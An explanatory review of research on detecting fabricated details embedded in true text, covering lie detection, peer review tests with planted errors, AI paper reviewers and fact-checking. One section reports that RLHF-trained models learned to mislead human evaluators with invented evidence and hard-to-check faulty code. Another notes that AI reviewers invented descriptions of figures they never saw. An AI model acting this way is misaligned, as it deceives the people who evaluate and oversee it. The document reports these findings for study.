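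Psychologists call this knowledge neglect, the failure to use knowledge that one has. It also occurs without a story. People tend to find a statement truer when they encounter it again, and *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* found that this happens with false statements even when people know better. Readers who repeat a story's error on a test may not believe it, because the story may just be the first thing that comes to mind. But repeating it does show that they took in the error without rejecting it.

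Many obvious remedies fail. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that warning people about errors, before or after they read the stories, did not reduce how often they repeated them. Reading the stories more than once didn't help either. Readers repeated more errors when the stories were slowed down, even though this should have given them time to notice the errors.

In *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, studying the questions with their correct answers shortly before reading a story protected readers against learning the story's errors, but having to recall the answers on their own did not.

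Making people judge each claim as they read can overcome knowledge neglect. Readers who had to mark whether each sentence contained an error repeated fewer errors later, which suggests that a general intention to be careful fades unless it is constantly renewed. Brashier, then at Harvard University, and her colleagues had people rate the truth of statements when they first saw them. Repetition then no longer made the statements seem truer, but only if people had the relevant knowledge.

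Advice to the public tends to rely on the reader's suspicion. Fazio (2020), in *Fact or fake*, recommends pausing and double-checking anything that feels too good to be true. She reports that people became less willing to share false headlines when they had to explain how they knew whether a headline was true. The advice is sensible for news on social media, where false stories are often sensational, but a date that is two days off in a biography of Marie Curie gives readers no such reason to check it.

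### Answers written by a language model

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, ran a similar test on text from the September 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a model that is now outdated. They had it answer general questions correctly, then asked it to rewrite each answer with either subtle or obvious fabrications. The correct answer to "What color is the sun when viewed from space?" was white. The subtle fabrication changed this to pale violet, and the obvious one changed it to neon green and claimed that the world's space agencies were keeping the color secret.

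Each of 419 participants saw six answers of each kind and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. About half of the participants also saw a notice beside every answer warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

On average, participants could tell the three kinds apart. Genuine answers scored 3.99, slightly altered ones 3.21 and heavily altered ones 2.43. But the score for slightly altered answers was still on the accurate side of the scale. Participants correctly identified 72% of the genuine answers, 53% of the heavily altered ones and 29% of the slightly altered ones. They wrongly judged at most 28% of genuine answers inaccurate, almost the same as the share of slightly altered answers they caught. The true figure may be lower because they could also choose the middle of the scale.

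The warning helped a little. Readers detected 32% of slight alterations, up from 25%, and 57% of heavy ones, up from 48%, while their ratings of genuine answers barely changed. It worked better than warnings did with stories, perhaps because it appeared beside every answer. But readers still missed about two-thirds of the slight alterations, and they were no less likely to "like" or share false answers.

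The experiment may even overstate how well readers usually catch errors. Everyone had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which people seldom do when reading for their own purposes, and the story experiments suggest that this kind of prompting improves detection. The false detail about the sun was also the answer to the question, so readers would have been paying attention to it. If the attention account is right, a wrong date in the fourth sentence of a long answer should be harder to notice. However, GPT-3.5 had invented the errors on request, and the errors a model makes unprompted may be easier or harder to spot.

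### Brain responses to false words

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether some part of the brain still registers a false word when the reader misses it. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. On each trial, a participant looked at a picture for six seconds, read a sentence about it one word at a time, and then said whether the sentence matched the picture. A language model that can process images had written the sentences, and half of them contained an error. The 27 participants each completed 120 trials and were right 84.29% of the time.

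They caught between 86% and 91% of the false sentences, depending on the type of error. Their overall accuracy was lower, so they must have wrongly rejected about a fifth of the true ones.

When participants noticed a false word, their brains responded more strongly to it than to true words. The difference began within about a tenth of a second and continued past half a second. When they missed a false word, their brain responses did not differ significantly from those to true words at any stage. Zhu and colleagues conclude that missed errors do not trigger the brain's usual checking process.

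This may be right, but the evidence is limited. Participants missed only about seven of their 60 false sentences, too few to measure a faint signal well, and the study could reliably detect only medium or large effects. The missed errors may also have registered in the brain. About 0.4 seconds after a word appears, the brain produces a response called the N400, which is larger when the word fits its context badly. The N400 responses to missed and noticed false words did not differ significantly either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that readers may sense the conflict without becoming aware of it.

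They also trained software to classify words from the EEG signals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best program scored 0.94 at separating noticed false words from true ones, but 0.53 at separating missed false words from true ones. The low score is weaker support for their conclusion than it appears, because the program also scored only 0.55 at separating missed false words from noticed ones. If the brain responded to missed false words as it does to true ones, the program should have easily separated them from noticed ones. More likely, the software had too few missed words to learn from.

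The task also differs from reading an article. Participants judged single sentences against their memory of a picture they had just seen, which gave them a record independent of the text. The researchers had also screened out sentences that were absurd in themselves, so a reader without the picture would have had little basis for judging them. The 84% is therefore weak evidence of how well people judge a text by its plausibility.

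### What users say they look for

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About two-thirds of the chatbot users among them said they had come across hallucinations. Of these, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and another 5% named intuition or common sense. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment gave similar reasons for doubting an answer. The most common was claims they couldn't verify (71%), followed by logical errors and a lack of common sense (about 58% each).

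Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) surveyed 63 computer engineering students for *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*. Slightly more than half of the usable comments described judging the answer directly. The students became suspicious when an answer was illogical, unexpected, too long, too general or unsourced, or when the model repeated itself or agreed with everything they said.

These surveys can only describe the errors that people caught. Someone who has accepted a false date doesn't know there is anything to report. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants recognised this problem, saying that they hadn't noticed any hallucinations but couldn't rule them out. That 58% of users found hallucinations through poor quality doesn't mean that most hallucinations occur in bad answers, because people may only be catching the ones that do.

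A fabricated detail in otherwise accurate text, such as a wrong date, need not be illogical, too long or too general. Ryser and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people trusted answers more when they were fluent and well organised, and when they came with references, even fabricated ones. Readers who rely on these qualities will therefore be least suspicious of the text in which a fabrication is hardest to see.

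People often rely on the same signs to decide whether to look anything up. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% said they always verify what the model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Those who check selectively often do so because the matter is important, which is a good reason, but others wait until something seems wrong. "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct," one wrote. People who check this way won't look up a fabrication that seems plausible to them. The 38% may be too high, since some people who claimed to verify everything also admitted to accepting the model's summaries uncritically.

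Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition as a filter when verification isn't feasible. This is a reasonable way to reject obvious nonsense, but they acknowledge that intuition can also create unwarranted confidence. A user who treats an answer as checked because it seems right is worse off than one who knows it hasn't been checked.

The students mentioned verification in 46% of their comments. Of those comments, 70% described comparing the answer with something else, such as lecture slides, a textbook or a test run of the code. The other 30% described asking the same model the question again, or asking it for a source or how confident it was. One student had asked a model for a scientist's biography and received an answer full of dates and achievements. The student looked them up online and found that "some of the facts were wrong or completely made up".

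## Experiments on lies told inside true accounts

A person can try to hide a false detail by telling the truth about everything around it. Psychologists call this deliberate kind of embedded fabrication an embedded lie. *Cues to deception* (Caso, Cavagnis and colleagues, 2023) mentions a convicted murderer who told the truth about one part of the day and lied about another. Some journalists have similarly mixed invention with real reporting.

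People are poor at detecting lies of any kind. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), reported an average accuracy of about 54%, where guessing would score 50%. People correctly judged 61.3% of true messages and 47.6% of lies. They mistook the other 38.7% of true messages for lies, so a lie was only about 1.2 times as likely as a true message to be judged a lie. If 2% of messages were lies, a message judged to be a lie would have about a 2.4% chance of being one.

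*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses these results and examines the equal mix of truths and lies that nearly all such experiments use. The mix affects scores because people tend to believe what they hear. If 98% of the messages were true, the same judges would score about 61% without being any better at spotting lies.

### What self-described good liars do

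The liar seems to matter more than the judge. Earlier research found that people differ more consistently in how easily others can read their lies than in how readily they believe other people. Verigin, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, therefore asked liars about their methods. They surveyed 194 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, most of them Americans. Each rated their own skill at deceiving others from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the 68 who chose 8 or more as good liars and the 51 who chose 3 or less as poor ones. Participants then ticked the verbal strategies they used from a list:

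| Strategy | Good liars | Poor liars |
|---|---|---|
| Embed the lie in a true story | 65% | 26% |
| Tell a plausible story | 63% | 33% |
| Give details the other person cannot check | 52% | 24% |
| Avoid or stay vague about details | 31% | 55% |
| Invent everything | 9% | 4% |

Only 14 of the 194 said they invented everything.

The survey is weak evidence that these strategies work. Nobody tested whether the good liars could fool anyone, and most of their recent lies may have been too trivial for anyone to challenge. The list may also have influenced the answers. When participants first described their strategies in their own words, 28% of good liars and 14% of poor ones mentioned sticking to truthful information, a difference that was not statistically significant.

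### Why wholly false accounts are easier to detect

Much of the research on lying has compared wholly true accounts with wholly false ones. This gives experimenters certainty about who lied, which real cases rarely provide. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of real criminal suspects in which a method called Scientific Content Analysis appeared to be about 85% accurate. But the researcher mostly didn't know which suspects had lied, and the method has shown no sign of working in laboratory tests where the truth was known.

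The simple design makes lies look more distinctive than they usually are. One well-tested method, Reality Monitoring, is based on the assumption that a truthful account comes from memory and a lie from imagination. Memories should contain more sights, sounds, places and times, and imagined events more reasoning, such as "I must have had my coat on, as it was very cold that night". But a liar can describe a real dinner and change only the day, from Thursday to Saturday, so that every sight and sound in the account still comes from memory.

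Mixing in true material also dilutes any difference between true and invented text. Suppose true accounts contain 12 sensory details per 100 words and invented ones contain 9. If a third of an account is invented and the rest is as detailed as a true account, it will average 11. An article with one invented sentence in fifty will average 11.94, and no reader or program could detect that difference against the ordinary variation between writers.

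Lying about one part of an account may change how a person tells the true parts. In an experiment described by Vrij and colleagues, truth tellers and liars carried out the same mission, but the liars had to leave out one aspect of it when they described it. The liars gave fewer details even about the parts that both groups described truthfully, apparently because they wanted to keep their stories simple. This effect may help someone interviewing a nervous suspect, but there is less reason to expect it from a language model, which doesn't worry about being caught.

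### Two versions of the same event

Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, built a collection of 2,088 accounts to study embedded lies. Each participant described an event from their own life twice, once truthfully and once with embedded lies. The order varied so that practice would not favour one version. Participants then highlighted their lies, rated how central and how deceptive each one was, and said where it came from.

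On average, the lies made up 32% of the words in the deceptive version. Participants drew 46% of the lies from past experience and 34% from imagination. Imagined events, which are the typical lie according to Reality Monitoring, were therefore less common than lies drawn from experience.

The researchers then trained software to tell the two versions apart. Their best result came from Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta that they trained further on labelled examples. It classified 64% of the accounts correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis* (2025), reports minimal linguistic differences between the true and deceptive accounts and attributes the difficulty of telling them apart to this similarity. A newer and larger model might do better, but it would still have few differences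 to detect.

An accuracy of 64% is less useful in practice than it sounds. If the software were equally accurate on both kinds of account, and one account in ten contained lies, only about one flag in six would be correct. The software also judged each account as a whole, so even after a correct flag, a reader would still have to work out which third of the account was false.

Higher scores on other collections of lies don't show that other software is better. The score of the model from an earlier study, *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, fell from 79% to 56% on embedded lies, partly because a wholly invented account contains more false text for software to find. The way researchers collect the accounts also affects scores. If the truths and the lies come from different people, or concern different events, software can score well by learning to recognise the people or the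 events. Loconte and Kleinberg largely prevented this by having the same person write both the true and the deceptive version of the same event.

Some high lie-detection scores come from interviews, where the interviewer can make lying harder by, for example, asking unexpected questions. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of such techniques in which observers who knew which verbal cues to look for reached 76% accuracy, compared with 52% for those who didn't. A reader who has only the finished document can't question the writer this way.

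### Truths, half-truths and inventions in Italy

Caso and colleagues compared embedded lies directly with both truths and complete inventions, which they believed no one had done before. They asked 78 Italian university students to describe a memorable day from the past year. A third told the truth, a third lied about the whole event, and a third told the truth about half the day and lied about the rest. They gave all the students two days' notice and promised them an extra exam point if the interviewer believed them.

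The researchers counted three kinds of detail. Complications, such as a delayed train, make a story less simple, and truth tellers usually report more of them than liars do. Common-knowledge details are things anyone could say about a well-known situation, such as visiting the Statue of Liberty on a trip to New York. Self-handicapping strategies are excuses for not saying more, such as "it all happened very quickly". Liars usually produce more of the last two.

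Of the three measures, only complications distinguished any of the groups. Truth tellers averaged 8.3 complications, students who embedded lies 6.5, and those who invented everything 5.0. The difference between true accounts and complete inventions was statistically significant, but accounts with embedded lies did not differ significantly from either. Self-handicapping, one of the other two measures, was so rare that most accounts contained none.

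The averages fall in the order that dilution would produce, with half-false accounts about halfway between the others. But an experiment with only 26 students in each group would usually fail to detect a difference as small as the one observed between truths and embedded lies, so the result doesn't show that embedded lies contain as many complications as the truth.

The students' own reports further complicate the comparison. Those told to lie about the whole event rated the amount of lying in their accounts at 75% on average, so even the "complete" inventions seem to have contained some truth. The students with embedded lies reported putting the most effort into preparing. Caso and colleagues suggest that they had to keep the false half from contradicting the true half. If so, that effort went into removing the kind of inconsistency that a plausibility check can find.

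### Counting details that could be checked

Nahari, Vrij and Fisher introduced a different test, the verifiability approach, in 2014. Liars know that detailed stories sound more believable, but details can also give an investigator something to check. Liars can avoid this by offering details that nobody can check. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* contrasts a suspect who claims to have been alone in her kitchen during a burglary with one who claims to have been on the number 25 bus.

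The fullest version of the method has four steps:

1. The interviewer warns the speaker that someone may check the account and asks for details that make this possible. Researchers call this request the information protocol.
2. The speaker gives the account.
3. A coder marks each detail about what the speaker did or perceived, where, and when.
4. The coder counts the details that an investigator could check. These concern activities that the speaker shared with an identifiable person, that such a person witnessed, that a camera recorded, or that left a trace such as a receipt or a phone call.

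A higher count of checkable details suggests that an account is true. One student wrote that the person at a cafeteria counter had said a sandwich would take five minutes. The coders treated this as checkable because the place and time would identify that person.

Two meta-analyses give similar estimates of how well the count separates truth tellers from liars. They measure the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people within each group vary. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) found a gap of 0.49 across 28 comparisons, and *The verifiability approach* (2021) found 0.42 across 20 comparisons with 1,532 people. If the counts in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, and half the speakers were liars, the best possible cutoff would classify about 60% correctly with a gap of 0.49 and 58%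 with a gap of 0.42. According to Vrij and colleagues, the gap grows to 0.80 when interviewers ask for checkable details, which would correspond to about 66% classified correctly.

These estimates may be generous, because the inventors of the method took part in most of the early research. *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) reports what may have been the first study without any of the inventors as an author. Of 72 participants, some stole and copied an exam on a university campus, while the others went about their usual business for 15 minutes. All were warned that the interviewer would check their account, then wrote that they had spent the time innocently. Truth tellers gave an average of 7.2 checkable details and liars 3.8, an effect size of 0.50, compared with 1.14 in the original experiment.

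Counting every detail, checkable or not, worked better in both experiments, with gaps of 0.80 and 1.56. Verschuere and colleagues therefore question whether sorting the details adds anything. If it doesn't, the method is mostly another measure of how detailed an account sounds. However, fewer than half of their participants thought it likely that anyone would check their details, so a credible threat of checking may have a larger effect than the experiment showed.

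### How liars can adapt

Explaining to everyone what the coder counts seems to improve the test, even though liars learn it too, because honest speakers can usually supply more checkable details and a liar who invented the whole event cannot. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* describes liars padding their accounts with details that nobody can check, much as the good liars in Verigin and colleagues' survey said they did. Padding can defeat a test that counts all details, but it doesn't raise the number of checkable ones. Support for the padding theory is limited, since neither meta-analysis found that liars reliably give more uncheckable details than truth tellers.

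An embedded lie is a more serious problem. A student who stole an exam might really have bought a sandwich on the way, and could offer the receipt, the time and the cashier's name. The account would score well even though none of these details covered the theft itself. The original verifiability experiments compared completely true statements with completely untrue ones, so they provide little evidence about this strategy. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* also found a smaller gap between true and false statements when speakers had an incentive to seem credible, as most real liars do.

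An honest person can also fail a count of checkable details. Someone who spent the evening alone at home has few to offer, and Caso and colleagues point out that an account can be true even if there is no recording to prove it.

Counting checkable details is still a judgement based on the account alone. It is useful mainly because it gives the investigator a list of things to look up. The receipt can confirm the sandwich purchase, and a camera near the mailbox can show whether the student took the exam. Once the investigator checks a record that covers the false part, it no longer matters how well the liar tells the story.

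Another method, the strategic use of evidence, relies on such records from the start. The interviewer has some evidence, such as footage of a suspect collecting a package at a station, but first asks general questions and reveals the evidence gradually. Liars tend to avoid or deny the incriminating facts, so their accounts conflict with the footage. A meta-analysis of eight studies found a gap of 1.06 standard deviations between liars and truth tellers in how well their accounts agreed with the evidence, the largest that Vrij and colleagues report for any of the interview methods they compare. They suggest that lies may be easier to detect when there is evidence to compare with the statement, but note that researchers designed these experiments to give the interviewer useful evidence.

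## Tests of expert reviewers, raters and fact-checkers

Before a scientific journal accepts an article, it usually asks a few experts in the field to review the manuscript. These peer reviewers know far more about the subject than an ordinary reader, and looking for faults is part of their job. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested them by planting errors in medical manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers mention.

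### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

In 1998, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into an article that the journal was about to publish. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The average reviewer mentioned two errors. Nobody mentioned more than five, and 16% mentioned none. The researchers had also hidden the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither step significantly affected how many errors reviewers found.

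William Baxt and colleagues described a similar test the same year in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* They sent a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial to the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The roughly 200 who replied missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

The largest of the three trials involved 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each of three manuscripts. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each manuscript. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first manuscript, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Individual reviewers varied widely. *Variability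 among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites a trial with nine planted errors, apparently this one, in which nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none.

Training helped only briefly. Some of the 607 reviewers attended a workshop, others received a self-study package, and a control group got neither. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reported that the two trained groups then found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Six months later the benefit had disappeared. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviewers'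 reports, although the results varied a good deal. Haste doesn't seem to be the main problem, since reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent nearly two hours on a manuscript.

These counts may understate what reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor who seems to have reviewed a manuscript for one such trial, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had sent a quick paragraph pointing out a fatal problem and gone back to her regular work. She thought many other reviewers would have done the same, and nobody asked her for a fuller list of problems.

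Her objection is partly right, but it can't explain the worst results. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. This flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments can make the groups differ from the start. Over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. The reviewers who did not recommend rejection also found fewer errors overall, even though they hadn't dismissed the manuscript over a single flaw and so had more reason to list everything they saw.

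Experts reading the same report also notice different discrepancies. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 trial reports, looking for discrepancies that nothing in the report could explain. Together with a senior colleague, they confirmed 479. Of these, 62% were spotted by only one of the three readers and 14% by all three. These figures imply that the average reader found about 46% of the discrepancies, and the true rate is lower if all four people missed some. The median reading took 23 minutes.

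According to an editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in one clinical trial report. The three scientists did much better, perhaps largely because they were looking specifically for discrepancies.

### Errors that leave no trace in the manuscript

Reviewers could have detected most of the planted errors in these trials by reading the text closely. For example, the methods section described biased randomisation, and the conclusions didn't match the results. An invented fact may not leave any such sign in the text.

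Suppose a trial enrolled 398 patients but its authors report 412 and adjust every total and percentage to fit. A reviewer could study the manuscript closely without finding the error, but checking the hospital's enrolment records would quickly reveal it. A 30% hit rate for flawed methods therefore can't be used as an estimate of how many invented facts reviewers catch. If anything, it is too high, because reviewers who miss 70% of the errors visible in a manuscript are unlikely to do better with errors that aren't visible there.

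Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. Context here presumably means how the study fits with earlier research, which a reviewer can judge only by knowing that research or looking it up.

An experiment from the early 1980s comes closer to the problem of embedded fabrications. Two researchers resubmitted 12 published psychology articles to the same journals 18 to 32 months after they first appeared. They kept the real research but replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers detected a resubmission, even though checking the journal's own back issues would have exposed it.

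The same experiment also gives reason to doubt the criticisms that reviewers do make. The journals rejected eight of the nine articles that nobody recognised, although they had already published all nine. In trials with planted errors, researchers usually count the errors that reviewers find but not the unjustified criticisms, so the results can't show what share of the criticisms are justified.

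### Software that reviews papers

Language models now write many peer reviews, officially or otherwise, and researchers have tested them with planted errors too. In an early test described in *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*, GPT-4 found 7 of 13 errors, about as many as human reviewers. In another test, on 15 short medical articles, it struggled with major problems such as a title that didn't match the contents, and it paid too much attention to typos. GPT-4 is several generations old, so both results are mainly of historical interest.

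Newer systems can find far more errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested leading models and two commercial reviewing tools on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems combined caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. An omission is like a good fabrication because no sentence in the manuscript looks wrong.

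Litvak did not measure false positives. This matters especially for the combined result, because pooling several systems' flags also pools all their false alarms. Pooling human reviewers may add more variety than pooling AI reviewers, which seem to resemble one another. In one comparison, the overlap between pairs of reviewers was 21% for AI and 3% for humans.

Other tests had much worse results. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion, and the best reviewer mentioned 27% of the errors. Some of the missed errors appeared in the software's working log but not in its review. Greenhalgh says human reviewers do much the same, leaving out errors they have noticed.

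Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi planted 145 errors but left the contradicting evidence in place, so every error could be detected from the manuscript. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold increase in speed when the results section still gave 2.25. Asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to cross-check the abstract, results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%.

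In half of the reviews they wrote from the text alone, the two models also made up descriptions of figures they had never received. When they received the figures, they found fewer errors and gave the papers higher scores.

Alharbi compared the models with human reviewers only on scores. On a scale of 1 to 10, people gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 and clearly accepted ones 6.8, whereas the models gave every group between 7.0 and 8.1. The human scores differ partly because Alharbi used them to define the groups, but the models' uniformly high scores still count against them as reviewers.

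Most of these tests are of little use for comparing people with current software on the same planted errors, but they help show which errors either kind of reviewer can find without opening another source.

### Errors about what another paper says

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, separated errors that a reviewer can find inside a paper from errors about other papers. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. The numerical errors included swapped digits and percentages that added up to more than 100. The citation errors misrepresented a source. Subtle ones slightly changed a value taken from an earlier paper, and blatant ones reversed the earlier paper's conclusion. Finding the citation errors usually requires checking whether the cited source supports the claim.

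They tested 12 AI reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which has to download and read the cited papers. Another was Claude Code, a programming assistant from Anthropic that could run calculations and download papers if it chose to. These are the hit rates for Skepthical and three of the other strongest systems, all working from similarly detailed instructions:

| Reviewer | Numerical errors, astrophysics | Citation errors, astrophysics | Numerical errors, machine learning | Citation errors, machine learning |
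|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 18.2% | 91.1% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 20.9% | 84.4% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code | 91.1% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Skepthical | 80.0% | 46.7% | 91.1% | 53.3% |

In astrophysics, all four systems found most of the numerical errors, but the three that weren't required to read the cited papers found about a quarter of the citation errors or fewer. Skepthical, which was required to read the papers, did much better as a result but still missed more than half of the citation errors, so a checker can miss errors even when it has the right source.

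Giving a reviewer the means to look something up evidently doesn't ensure that the reviewer will use them. With detailed instructions, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 programs to check the astrophysics papers' mathematics and numbers, but it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. When given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it just read each manuscript and replied.

Forcing the models to read the cited papers did not help in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models already know that field's literature well. By their classification, 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning could be caught with general knowledge of the field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also did better in machine learning on the errors that seemed to require reading the cited paper.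 Human specialists should have a similar advantage with classic papers in their own field, but not with obscure ones.

The test had only 45 citation errors in each field, and the researchers built the system that came out ahead in astrophysics. That system's overall lead nearly vanished when they gave GPT-5.5 shorter instructions, with the system finding 70.6% of all astrophysics errors and GPT-5.5 finding 68.9%. A panel of language models decided whether each review had identified an error, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper.

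On the study's papers without planted errors, the panel judged fewer than 10% of most systems' flags to be clearly wrong. That figure reflects precision, not the false-alarm rate. Mathematical flags were much less reliable, with the panel rejecting 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

People also judge text when they help to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company collects people's ratings of a model's answers, trains a second program to imitate the ratings, and adjusts the model so that its answers score well with that program. This rewards correct answers only as far as the raters can recognise them. If raters can't tell fabrications from facts, the model may learn to produce convincing fabrications.

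Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers hired through a freelance website, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

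The evaluators did this for each model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were seeing. For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other imitated users' preferences on a public website for comparing chatbots. The team had too few human ratings to do the same for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, a rule that matched evaluators' judgements fairly well.

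| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Passage questions, chatbot preferences | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

After RLHF, evaluators approved a larger share of answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. In the first row, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before RLHF and 35% after. Their overall error rate there rose to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

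The evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. On passage questions they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. Most of them still did worse, including nine of the ten programmers.

After RLHF, the models were better at supporting wrong answers. Before training, a model might switch from defending one answer to defending the other, or invent evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with quotations full of figures on the British and Australian economies, and an evaluator accepted the answer, giving the statistics as a reason. The models' faulty programs also became harder to read and more likely to pass every test the evaluator had written.

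The evaluators had the passage in front of them and could have exposed an invented quotation by comparing it with the text. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or perhaps 3,700 words, which is far more than most people can read in three minutes. Somebody short of time may judge the argument by how it sounds. Some of the models' evidence was also real text taken out of context, and searching for the quoted words would not expose that.

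This experiment is partly dated, since both models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time might have done better. It also doesn't show that RLHF always has this effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The problem came from rewarding answers that looked correct, so a plausibility check makes a poor training target.

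### When people may look outside the text

Professional fact-checkers approach an unfamiliar web page differently from other educated readers. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew showed this in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019) by watching ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge the reliability of websites on social and political questions.

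Although historians are experts at evaluating documents, they and the students tended to stay on the site and read it closely. Features that anyone can fake, such as an official-looking logo or web address, often misled both groups. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new browser tabs and searched for what other people said about the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better-supported conclusions in much less time.

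The study had ten fact-checkers, too few to measure their advantage precisely, and the groups differed in more than their reading habits. Still, the historians' difficulties fit the rest of the evidence. Close reading tests whether a text is plausible, and even skilled readers can't use it to get information that isn't on the page.

Searching online can also make people's judgments worse. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, published in *Nature*, Kevin Aslett and colleagues report five experiments in which they asked people to judge recent news articles and encouraged some to search online first. Those who searched were more likely to believe the false articles. Searching also raised belief in true articles from low-quality sources, so it made people more trusting without helping them tell true from false.

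The quality of the search results can explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Aslett and colleagues recorded participants' search results with a browser extension and found that the harmful effect was concentrated among people who got low-quality results. They blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. A new false story is likely to be such a topic, because other unreliable sites may repeat it before anyone has investigated it.

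Bayes' rule shows how a sensible reader can be misled by finding the same story on a second site. Suppose the reader thinks an article is as likely to be false as true, then finds another site that reports the same story. If the reader assumes that this would happen for 95% of true stories and 5% of false ones, the probability that the article is false falls from 50% to 5%. But if unreliable sites copy one another so much that false stories turn up elsewhere as often as true ones, the second site is not evidence, and the probability should have stayed at 50%.

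The choice of search terms also matters. Searching for the headline of a false story tends to return pages that repeat the story. The fact-checkers searched for the organisation, which can turn up information it doesn't control, such as news coverage of its funding. They were also better at deciding which results to trust, a skill that ordinary users may not have.

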